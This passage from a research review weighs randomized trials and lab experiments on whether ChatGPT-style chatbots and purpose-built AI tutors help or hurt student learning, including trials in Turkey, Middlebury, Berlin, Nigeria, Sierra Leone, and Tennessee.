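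Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 scored 0.91 points higher on average, and about 20 percent of them had used it. If the whole difference came from these users, they gained an average of about 4.5 points (0.91 divided by 0.20). When the researchers included estimated scores for students who skipped the exam, the gain for users was 6.9 points, but the 90 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.3 to 14.1.

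The gain for users is plausible but poorly established, because the fall in participation casts doubt on the assumption behind both figures. If the offer caused 4.3 in every 100 students to skip the exam, and those students would have averaged about 77, their absence alone would raise the average from 86.1 to 87.0. Estimating the missing scores corrects for this only to the extent that the researchers' information about each student predicts who skips an exam. Students also took the exam online, and the researchers could not check whether they used the public version of ChatGPT.

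The chatbot was also not fully ordinary, because the researchers had instructed it not to give homework solutions. Only 1 to 4 percent of conversations were attempts to get them anyway. If users did learn more, this may be because most asked about programming concepts and the details of the language.

#### Permission in a university course

Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025), in *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, compared two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that had different rules about AI. The same instructor taught both sections on the same days, with the same homework and paper exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and they spent half of the first lecture learning how to use it well. The 28 students in the morning section could not use AI and got advice on other ways to study.

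The sections did not differ detectably in exam scores or final grades, and homework scores were high in both. On the first midterm, the AI section scored 5.3 points higher, but the difference shrank to 1.6 points after the researchers adjusted for earlier grades and other characteristics. There was no sign of an effect on the second midterm.

The university announced the results under the heading *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. With 57 students, the margin of error is about half an SD in either direction, so the true effect could be a loss more than twice the size of the one in Turkey or a gain as large as good human tutoring produces. Rojas, who taught both sections, notes in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that the AI section scored higher on every component of the course and that a larger study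 might find a real difference.

The researchers also had not assigned students to the two sections at random, and half of the morning section had transferred from another college, compared with a quarter of the afternoon section. The ban covered work done at home, where some students may have used AI anyway. Students allowed to use AI reported spending less time on the course outside class. Learning as much in less time would be a benefit that exam scores don't measure, but the hours were self-reported, and the exam comparison was too imprecise to show that these students learned as much.

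#### A required assignment with ChatGPT

A required assignment is harder for students to ignore than an offer of a chatbot or permission to use one. In *AI-Enhanced Test Preparation and Student Performance*, Milovanska-Farrington and Tomberlin (2026) studied 95 students in three sections of an introductory microeconomics course. All three sections received five sample questions before the third exam. For each sample question, students in one section had to ask ChatGPT for two similar questions with solutions, solve one of them, and then compare answers. A second section could do this for extra credit, and the third had no such assignment.

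The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group's scores change over time. Between the second exam and the third, the average fell by 7.3 points in the section with the required assignment and by 6.0 points in the section without one, a difference of −1.3 points. With the first exam as the baseline, the difference was −5.9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

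The method works only if the two sections would otherwise have changed in parallel, and they may not have. Between the first two exams, before anyone had the assignment, the section that would later receive it lost 4.6 points relative to the other. The safest reading is that the assignment did not produce a large gain. Solving extra questions is retrieval practice, which should help, but each question came with its solution, and the researchers suspect that some students completed the task without trying to understand it.

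## Short laboratory experiments

Researchers running a trial in a real course can't see whether students use a banned chatbot at home or how they spend the time AI saves them. In a laboratory, researchers can watch the screens and control study time. But the participants are usually paid volunteers who spend an hour or two studying a topic they often won't need again, and no course grade depends on the result.

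In two of these experiments, students who studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, unlike the students who practised with ordinary chatbots in the Turkish and Chinese trials. Other laboratory experiments found no clear effect, and three short online experiments found losses.

### Gains from reading about a new topic

At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned each student one of three topics: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most students knew little about their topic and answered only 30 percent of the questions correctly on an initial test. They then got a short introductory text and up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write about 500 words on it. Students allowed to use AI had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the control group had Google. Two supervisors in each room watched for rule-breaking.

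The control group's test scores rose by about 1 SD during the session, and access to AI added another 0.28 SD, roughly a quarter as much. A week later, the advantage was 0.21 SD (p = 0.068), and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 7 times in 100.

Some of the immediate gain came from cheating on the test. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the gain to 0.15 SD, while excluding those whom supervisors caught reduces it only to 0.24 SD. Contractor and Reyes also estimated the effect of cheating from how much higher the rule-breakers scored, and concluded that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Excluding the rule-breakers can reduce the gain by more than that because it also removes whatever they learned.

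#### The essays

Essays written with AI can't show how much students learned, because AI wrote part of them. A detection program flagged 7 percent of the control group's text as AI-generated, and the share was 22 percentage points higher among students with access to AI. Contractor and Reyes therefore had everyone write a second essay a week later, without AI, on a different question about the same topic. An AI model and people with postgraduate degrees graded both essays without access to the students' group assignments.

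Students who had been given access to AI scored 0.34 SD higher on the first essay and 0.24 SD higher on the second, though the second difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.083). The clearest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), which suggests that these students remembered more about the topic.

The essay results also changed between versions of the paper. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that access to AI improved the first essay only slightly, and that the gains a week later were in style and relevance to the question. The experiment was the same, so the differences must come from how the researchers graded the essays or analysed the grades. The test results changed less. The immediate gain was 0.27 SD in July and 0.28 SD in October, but the gain a week later fell from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

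#### Less writing and more reading

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with access to AI spent 48 percent of their time on writing, compared with 53 percent in the control group, and 49 percent on reading and searching, compared with 44 percent. This shift fits the researchers' model of tutoring and delegation, but it amounts to less than two minutes per student, probably too little to explain the whole gain in test scores. Students with AI access must also have learned more from each minute, perhaps because ChatGPT could explain whatever they did not understand. They also reported enjoying the work slightly more.

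#### A textbook with a chatbot beside it

Students made a similar gain in an experiment with no writing task. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Students could not take notes, open other websites or finish early. Some had only the text, while others could also ask a GPT-4 chatbot questions, either throughout the session or only after the first ten minutes. The chatbot drew its answers from the course material.

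On a 25-question test immediately afterwards, students who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the text. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the students who waited would do better than those with immediate access, whom they expected to skip the reading.

Most students with immediate access to the chatbot still read first. On average, students in this group read for 5.7 minutes before their first question, and they asked more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students had built up confusion that they could otherwise have resolved right away. But they also had ten fewer minutes with the chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect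 of waiting from the effect of less access. The difference of 0.21 SD between the two chatbot groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.066).

### Practice questions and programming exercises

AI has helped less when students used it on practice questions. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, taught 572 University of Nottingham students some Esperanto, an invented language that few people know. The students read a lesson for 15 minutes, worked on practice questions for about 20, and then took a 15-question exam without notes or AI. During the practice, the control group could browse the web but not open AI sites. The other students could use ChatGPT, and half of them also got written advice on how to learn with it.

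Contractor and Reyes calculate that students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD higher than the control group in the exam (less than a tenth of a question), and students who also got advice scored 0.12 SD lower (about a quarter of a question). With roughly 190 students in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 SD, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions but did not do detectably worse in the exam, possibly because they learned more from each question they attempted.

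In programming experiments, AI has greatly improved learners' work without clearly changing what they know. Contractor and Reyes summarise three of them. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave students in an introductory course at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java programming exercise with ChatGPT, an AI tutor called Iris, or no AI. Both AI tools raised exercise scores. On a supervised knowledge test without AI, students who had used ChatGPT improved by 0.01 SD less than the control group, and those who had used Iris by 0.07 SD less. These differences are tiny, but the analysis covers only 275 of the original 452 students, and losing so many can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

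Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found an even wider gap between assisted and unassisted work when they taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Some of the learners could use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and they did better than the others during training by 1.67 SD. On an immediate test without AI, the Codex group scored 61.3 percent and the others 62.9 percent, a difference of −0.05 SD. The homework-versus-exam gap was therefore 1.72 SD, with almost no sign of a loss in learning. A week later, the Codex group was ahead by 0.41 SD at modifying code, although this result was only marginally significant.

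The third programming study is somewhat more favourable to AI. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) conclude in *AI Meets the Classroom* that chatbots can both help and harm learning in programming classes. In their two laboratory experiments, German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT and then answered 20 questions without it. The ChatGPT group scored 0.25 SD higher in an experiment with 107 students and 0.42 SD higher in one with 69. Neither result is statistically significant. The average weighted by sample size is about 0.3 SD, with a margin of error about as large. A technical restriction prevented copying and pasting in the larger experiment, so its result may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

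### Giving up sooner without AI

Students who have relied on AI may also try less hard once they no longer have it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 paid participants recruited online in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*).

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. The second experiment repeated this design with improvements,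 and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

| Results on the final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control | Effect on share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 SD |
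| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 SD |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with GPT-5 could pass this check without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check together removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before the AI was available and based the exclusions on that test. The loss shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

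Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI solved 13 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 7 points more. Even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, nearly half of the loss would remain. A similar share would remain in both fraction experiments. The rest of the loss may come from missed practice, since the control group had just solved a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

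Liu and colleagues suggest that people skip more because AI changes their sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow and tiring. That feeling might wear off within an hour. Participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, so the experiments can't distinguish a temporary reluctance from a lasting loss of skill. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their payment was fixed and they had no exam ahead. A student whose grade depends on the next three problems would probably skip fewer of them.

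### Asking for explanations or for answers

The average effect of AI may conceal a difference between students who use it to understand the material and students who have it do the work. To look for one, Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations from Middlebury. Of the students who used it, 46 only had AI explain things or comment on their own work, 7 only had it write for them, and 20 did both. The researchers compared each set of students with the whole control group:

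| Difference from the control group, in SD | AI explained (46 students) | AI did both (20 students) | AI wrote (7 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate test, without AI | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| First essay, with AI | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI write for them submitted by far the best essays, with an advantage of 1.50 SD, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who had AI explain things submitted essays no better than the control group's. A week later they were ahead on both the test and the essay, although neither lead was statistically significant.

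This is weak evidence for the model of delegation, although it looks strong. The fall in essay quality is too large to be due to chance, but it is a poor measure of learning. AI had written most of the first essays, so these students would have lost their advantage without AI even if they had learned as much as everyone else. The test a week later is a better measure of what they learned, but the result for these seven students could plausibly be anywhere from 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above it.

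Students are also hard to sort into these categories. An AI model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students, instead of 7, in the group that only had AI write. Contractor and Reyes classified 32 percent of AI users this way in the July version of their paper and 9 percent in the October version.

Even with more students, the comparison could not show cause and effect, because students chose how to use AI. The seven who had it write for them already knew more about their topic, scoring 43 percent on the first test compared with 26 percent for those who had it explain. They also spent about a third less time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes adjusted for earlier test scores and other characteristics, but could not adjust for everything that leads a student to have AI write an essay.

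In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants with access to AI reported how they had used it. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, compared with 76 percent among those who asked for hints and 77 percent in the control group. The 37 people who had access but said they had not used it solved 89 percent. Their practice was much like the control group's, so AI can hardly explain why they did so much better. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though a short test at the start had not shown a clear difference. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less determined.

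#### Telling students how to use AI

Researchers can get around this problem by randomly choosing which students to steer towards explanations. In the Esperanto experiment, the researchers tried to do this by advising students to ask ChatGPT for examples and follow up with more questions, rather than simply look for answers. In their preregistered plan, *AI in the Classroom* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2024), they predicted that students with this advice would do better than the control group and that students with ChatGPT alone would do worse, but neither prediction came true.

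The advice led students to paste fewer practice questions into ChatGPT. Students who pasted more scored lower on the exam, and those who pasted the most scored below the control group's average. Yet pasting less did not lead to better exam results. Pasting may partly be a sign of a student who would have done badly anyway, or students may need more than 20 minutes to benefit from a new way of working. As they had predicted, Franco and colleagues found signs that women with high grades benefited from the advice, but other students benefited less or did worse.

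Stronger forms of steering have usually worked better. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly varied how students used the same AI, and test scores rose in four of them. One is the Turkish trial, where students whose chatbot withheld answers scored 0.18 SD higher than students whose chatbot supplied them. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) required secondary school students to take notes while using AI, which raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Hou and colleagues (2026) gave engineering students a structured sequence of prompts and found a gain of 0.78 SD, but only 95 students took part. Written advice alone raised scores by 0.22 SD in a study by Gallegos (2026) but did not raise them in the Esperanto experiment. The sixth experiment, Bassner and colleagues' comparison of Iris with ChatGPT, also showed no gain.

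These experiments provide better evidence than that from the seven Middlebury students that how students use AI affects what they learn. They also suggest that a requirement or restriction built into the software is more reliable than advice, which students can ignore.

### Whether fixed study time explains the gains

Contractor and Reyes point out that AI can change both how much students learn in an hour and how many hours they study. Their experiment measured only the first, because students in the laboratory had little else to do and most used the full 35 minutes. At home, a student whose essay is finished after ten minutes can stop studying, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

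If fixed study time explains the favourable results, other experiments that fix study time should also show gains, and losses should appear mainly in experiments where students set their own pace.

| Experiment | Study time | Task | Effect on test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes, mostly used in full | Reading and an essay | +0.28 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | 25 minutes | Reading a textbook | +0.34 SD (immediate access), +0.13 SD (delayed) |
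| Franco and colleagues | About 20 minutes of practice | Language questions | +0.04 SD (ChatGPT), −0.12 SD (with advice) |
| Bassner and colleagues | 90 minutes | Programming exercise | −0.01 SD (ChatGPT), −0.07 SD (Iris) |
| Bastani and colleagues (ordinary chatbot) | Supervised class sessions | Mathematics problems | −0.19 SD |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Own pace | Programming tasks | −0.05 SD |
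| Liu and colleagues | Own pace | Fractions and reading questions | −0.20 to −0.45 SD |

The losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, as does Strömberg and colleagues' finding that exam losses in the Chinese secondary schools were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. But several results do not. Students in Nottingham and Munich worked for a set period and learned no more with AI than without it. The Turkish students practised in supervised lessons, where they gained nothing by finishing early, and still did worse in the exam. Kazemitabaar and colleagues let learners work at their own pace and found almost no difference on the immediate test. So fixed time may help, but it does not guarantee a gain.

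One reason is that students can spend the same number of minutes on different things. In Nottingham, students with AI attempted fewer practice questions in the same time. At Middlebury, students with AI wrote less and read more, which prepared them well for a test of facts and concepts.

The type of task fits the results better than study time does. Both clear gains came from experiments in which students had to understand an unfamiliar text. The experiments that found no gain or a loss mostly gave students questions or exercises that AI could complete for them. In Berlin, students had no work to hand in that AI could have done for them. This pattern is roughly what research on tutoring and retrieval practice would predict. Lehmann and colleagues' experiments don't fit it neatly, because their students practised programming and seemed to do better with ChatGPT, but those results are too imprecise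 to be strong evidence for or against it.

The control groups also differed. In Berlin, students without AI could only read the same seven pages for 25 minutes, without taking notes. Almost any extra help might have improved on that. Students without AI at Middlebury and in Nottingham could search the web, so those studies compared AI with a stronger alternative.

Some or all of the disagreement may be chance. The effect of ordinary ChatGPT was 0.24 SD larger at Middlebury than in Nottingham, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.3 SD. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on tests taken without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That average combines ordinary chatbots with AI tutors designed to teach, and single sessions with programmes that lasted weeks,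 so it doesn't estimate the effect of using an ordinary chatbot for homework.

A direct test of the study-time explanation would randomly vary whether students could stop early, but none of the experiments in the table did this. The nearest evidence comes from Berlin, where Fischer and colleagues asked students how much they cared about avoiding boredom. Students who cared less than average gained about 0.50 SD from the chatbot, and students who cared more gained almost nothing. The researchers call this comparison only suggestive. But if students who care more about avoiding boredom gain almost nothing from AI in a room they can't leave, they are unlikely to gain more at home, where they can stop as soon as the homework is done.

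## Trials of AI tutors designed to teach

AI tutors designed to teach build good study habits into the software instead of relying on students to follow written advice. In the Turkish trial, students whose chatbot gave hints scored about the same on the exam as students without AI, while students with an ordinary chatbot scored lower. Several later trials of tutors designed to teach found clear gains, mostly of about 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations, though in some of them the comparison students got no extra help. Two large trials in American schools, where the comparison students also practised mathematics with a teacher or with software, found much smaller gains.

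### How a teaching tutor works

An AI tutor designed to teach takes the student through a lesson in steps that its designers mostly borrow from good human tutors. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutoring research, describes how good human tutors leave most of the thinking to the student.

A tutor first has to decide what to teach. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), the software gave the AI the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. For example, a student might add the numerators and denominators separately and answer that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors received all of a student's mistakes on a practice exam and used them to plan an hour's lesson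 and write new problems.

The tutor then asks how the student got 2/5. Its first hint is indirect, such as asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. A student who sees that the answer is less than 1/2, even after adding to 1/2, may find the mistake alone. If not, the tutor splits the problem into smaller parts, for example by asking for a number that both 2 and 3 divide into. Vanacore and colleagues report that indirect cues tend to teach more than other kinds of feedback. But a student who is truly stuck needs a demonstration or an explanation, and learns most by restating it in their own words.

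When the student tries again, the tutor checks the new answer, but it can do this reliably only if it has the correct answer. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which experts rejected 25 to 47 percent of the hints GPT-3.5 wrote, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 checked its own hints and found 14 percent inaccurate or unsuitable. In StudentBench, students disputed about 11 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's mathematics answers, the highest rate for any model, though the students may sometimes have been wrong.

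The tutor never gives the full solution, and once the student reaches 5/6 it sets another problem. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule that required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A student who got the AI to reveal one answer still had to solve the next problem. If these rules work, students get help and still practise retrieval.

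### Tutoring compared with no extra study

An after-school programme in Nigeria raised scores on a normal school exam. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City to extra English sessions. About half were interested, and the researchers chose participants from among them by lottery. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. Each session began with a prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Teachers walked around the room to keep students on task.

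Students who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English on the programme's final assessment and 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam. The second result is more convincing because the exam covered the whole year's material and the researchers had not designed it around their sessions. Both figures are intent-to-treat effects, and students attended 72 percent of the sessions on average.

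The students who lost the lottery got no extra sessions, so the winners had up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Those hours might have helped with any decent materials. De Simone and colleagues cite an Indian after-school programme that used older adaptive software, without generative AI, and raised scores by 0.23 SD in Hindi and 0.37 SD in mathematics over four and a half months. They also project that a full school year of their own programme would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, at least four times the average gain from human tutoring. This projection assumes that every further session would add as much as the first twelve did.

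*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp, produced a gain of about 0.36 SD in a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools. This trial has the same weakness, since the sessions with Rori supplemented ordinary teaching.

StudentBench compared an hour of tutoring with an hour of watching videos unrelated to the test. In the summer of 2026, 2,383 students, most of them aged 18 to 23, took a mathematics or verbal test modelled on the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching the videos, and took a second test without help. After adjustment for first scores, students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (plausible range 4.1 to 8.2), or between one and a half and two extra correct answers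 out of 27. This shows that an hour with an AI tutor helps more than an hour of not studying, but students might have gained as much from a good GRE book.

### Tutoring in place of lessons or revision

Extra time is a less likely explanation for the gain in Sierra Leone, where AI replaced part of the normal timetable. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the students were 13 to 15 years old, and the researchers randomly assigned classrooms within 12 schools. For eight weeks, students in the AI classrooms spent about half of their mathematics lessons working in pairs with Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, while the other classrooms continued as usual. The AI classrooms finished 0.26 SD ahead.

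Teachers received training for the AI lessons, set objectives for them and wrote opening prompts, so part of the students' gain may have come from more careful preparation. The AI lessons were also compared with ordinary lessons that teach relatively little. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that students there normally progress by only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The same tool might add less in places where students learn more from ordinary lessons.

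Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in an active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. They randomised which method came first. Active learning is a strong form of teaching in which students spend class time working on problems and discussing them instead of mainly listening. On a test straight after each lesson, students had learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor.

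Neither a weak comparison nor differences in ability between the groups can explain that result. But the researchers were testing their own tutor, on only two lessons, with no delay before the test. The tutor also contained a lot of prepared lesson content, which may account for some of the gain. Contractor and Reyes add that students could choose how long to spend with it. The experiment shows that a carefully built AI lesson can beat a good class on an immediate test, but not that students would learn more from a whole course of such lessons.

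In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly in English secondary schools. Medly is a platform that sets science questions, gives feedback on written answers and marks them by the standards of the GCSE, the national exam that students usually take at 16. Students in Years 9 and 10 (roughly ages 13 to 15) did one Medly activity of about half an hour each week for four weeks. The control group was asked to spend the same amount of time revising the same topic with anything except Medly, and some used other revision software.

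On a 35-mark test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the control group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD (plausible range 0.18 to 0.48). The gains were 0.31 SD in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, though the differences between subjects could be due to chance.

Harrison and colleagues call these findings preliminary, with good reason. Of the 929 students who took the first test, only 644 took the second, and the control group lost 33 percent of its students while the Medly group lost 28 percent. Medly gives practice at exam-style questions and the test consisted of five such questions, so students may have improved at answering in that style as well as at science. Only 6 of the 39 teacher-run trials returned a survey about what happened in the classroom, so it is hard to know how much revision the control students did.

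### AI tutors and human tutors

A comparison with human tutors addresses the concern that any individual help would have produced the gain. In StudentBench, students with AI tutors improved by 0.58 points less than students taught one to one by human tutors over video (90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more). Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, and it did. In separate analyses of the two subjects, they established equivalence in mathematics but not on the verbal test, where human tutors did better than the average AI tutor in all three areas. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, compared with an assumed $75 an hour for a human tutor.

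In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, a company with an online mathematics platform, ran a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive either a short written hint or a chat with a tutor when they got the first question of a topic wrong. For students with tutoring, they also randomized each chat, so that either a human tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM, an AI model that Google had trained for teaching, drafted them. A human tutor checked every draft and could change or replace it before the student saw it.

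| Share answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight afterwards | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students faced a new problem on a new topic. Students who received AI-drafted tutoring scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those who received human tutoring, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher. The researchers put the probability that the AI sessions were better at 93.6 percent. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and its main test was a single multiple-choice question that students had a 25 percent chance of guessing right.

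Human tutoring also raised success on the repeated question much more than on the new question from the next topic. Compared with a hint, a human tutor raised success by 25.8 points on the repeated question and 4.5 points on the new one. With AI drafts, the increases were 27.6 and 10.0 points.

The trial tested LearnLM under the supervision of human tutors, who sent 74.4 percent of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors most often stepped in to change the pace, because the AI kept asking questions after students had understood or lost patience. An unsupervised version might have driven some of those students away. The students also believed they were talking to a person, according to Oreopoulos and Low, and might have been less patient with a machine. Both developers took part in the trial and wrote the paper.

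AI can also advise the human tutor without writing to the student. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when AI gave their tutors suggestions, and the least experienced tutors benefited most.

### The same practice without AI

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the practice that comes with it. A student who spends half an hour on Medly answers a lot of science questions, which would help even if the feedback came from a printed answer sheet.

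Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the free learning website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the daily remedial mathematics sessions that struggling students already attended. The other grades continued with teacher-led practice and other software. Over two school years, being assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores on the district's mathematics test by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. The estimated gain for a student who took part for a full year was 0.14 SD.

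That is about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. Students could open the tutor with one click but used it little. Although 96 percent tried it, the typical student sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days and messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* and notes that his organisation did not design or run the study. The figure is fair for students who stay in the programme all year, but it includes the effect of the practice as well as the tutor.

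In the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues directly tested what AI adds by having more than 6,000 students practise for one lesson on NUMI, a mathematics platform built for the experiment. Everyone got the same kinds of videos, questions and worked solutions, and a random half also got an AI tutor. Students with the tutor spent over a minute and a half longer on each question in the first exercise and completed about one question fewer. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

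On a short test a week later, AI helped only students who also had to get three answers in a row correct during practice. Among them, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question type they had practised first, a gain that was only marginally significant, and no higher on a matching question they had not practised. The three-in-a-row rule, which did not itself involve AI, raised the share of students who reached three correct answers in practice by 28.7 points but had no clear effect on the later test, so it widened the gap between practice results and learning.

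These two trials suggest that the AI conversation contributes a small part of the gains that other studies credit to AI tutoring, at least when students use it little. The NUMI trial lasted a single lesson, and students in the Khanmigo trial rarely talked to the tutor. A tutor that students used every week might add more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of 6,000 students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, another mathematics tutor. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a state test than similar students who used it less, but the students were not assigned at random, and the keener ones may have practised more.

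### Tools designed by the course instructor

University instructors who built their own AI tools produced one of the larger gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students in 55 classes in statistics, data analysis and other applied subjects. The researchers gave instructors technical help and let them decide what to make. A lottery determined which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. The researchers compared the two groups by difference-in-differences, with exam scores from earlier terms as the baseline.

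Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD when each student counted equally (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally (0.02 to 0.51). The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, role-play with simulated clients and guides to the course materials, and a typical class combined several. Not all of the tools worked as planned, and one instructor who rewrote the instructions several times found that the chatbot still "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

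The long exposure and supervised exams make this better evidence than most single-session experiments. But it can't show which tools worked or whether students learned from the AI itself, since an instructor who spends weeks working out where students get stuck may also teach the course better. The researchers excluded classes that allowed AI in exams and those in which the instructor, curriculum or exams had changed substantially. These exclusions were reasonable, but they may have made the two groups less comparable. With only 44 class-terms in the main comparison, a few unusual classes could also affect the result.

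### Time, supervision and who ran the trial

| Trial | Gain on the test | What the comparison group did | Role of teachers or tutors | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.24 SD (English), 0.21 SD (school exam) | No extra sessions | Guided every session | World Bank researchers |
| StudentBench | 6.15 points | Watched unrelated videos | None in the AI group | Handshake AI, using other companies' models |
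| Sierra Leone | 0.26 SD | Ordinary lessons | Planned and led the lessons | Google, the developer, and Fab AI |
| Harvard | About twice the learning | Active-learning class | None during the AI lesson | The tutor's designers |
| British LearnLM trial | 10.0 points over hints, 5.5 over human tutors | Hints or human tutoring | Checked every message | Google and Eedi, the developers |
| Medly | 0.33 SD | Revised by other means | Set the work | Independent evaluators |
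| Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Usual remedial sessions | Supervised practice | Independent researchers |
| 19 universities | 0.26 to 0.32 SD | Same courses without the new tools | Designed the tools | Researchers working with instructors |

Extra teaching time could account for the whole gain in Nigeria, but not for the gains in Sierra Leone or at Harvard. Developers ran several of the most favourable trials and have an interest in good results, which is a reason to want independent repeats. However, the independent Medly trial found a gain at least as large as the one in Sierra Leone.

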